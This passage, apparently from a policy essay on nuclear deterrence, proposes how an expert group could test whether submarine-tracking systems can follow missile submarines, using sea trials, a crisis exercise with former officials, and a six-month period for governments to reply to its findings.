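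To help the group estimate how often a tracking system loses contact with a submarine, a navy could lend it a conventional submarine for a trial in an agreed stretch of sea. On some days the submarine would stay in port without the analysts' knowledge, to measure false alarms, and on others its captain could use decoys. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system loses contact in fewer than one hour in 1,000 would take about 3,000 hours, or roughly four months, without a single loss. That would be expensive, but a much shorter trial could show that a system fell far short of that standard. Navies that wanted to keep their submarines' noise levels secret could run the same software on their own recordings and report only the hourly rate of lost contact.

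The group would also want to know how governments react to uncertain news. In an exercise, organisers could tell former officials that a rival might have found one of their country's submarines, then record whether the officials wait, send more submarines to sea or prepare to launch on warning.

If a trial supported the published studies, the group might conclude with high confidence that no state is likely to be able to follow all American missile submarines in the open ocean by 2036. It might also conclude that the risk is greater for a country with one submarine at sea, especially as the submarine leaves a known port, but with only moderate confidence because it lacked data on the quietest submarines. Two members might disagree because they expect underwater drones to improve faster. The published version would give the hourly figures but omit the sounds used to detect the submarine. Omitting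 them would make the finding harder for outsiders to check, but publishing them would help others find submarines.

Governments with missile submarines would then have six months to reply. They might reject the finding or agree to keep underwater drones away from each other's submarine ports, where the danger is greatest and a violation is easiest to notice. The group would reopen the question early if anyone demonstrated a system that could track a quiet submarine continuously for a week.
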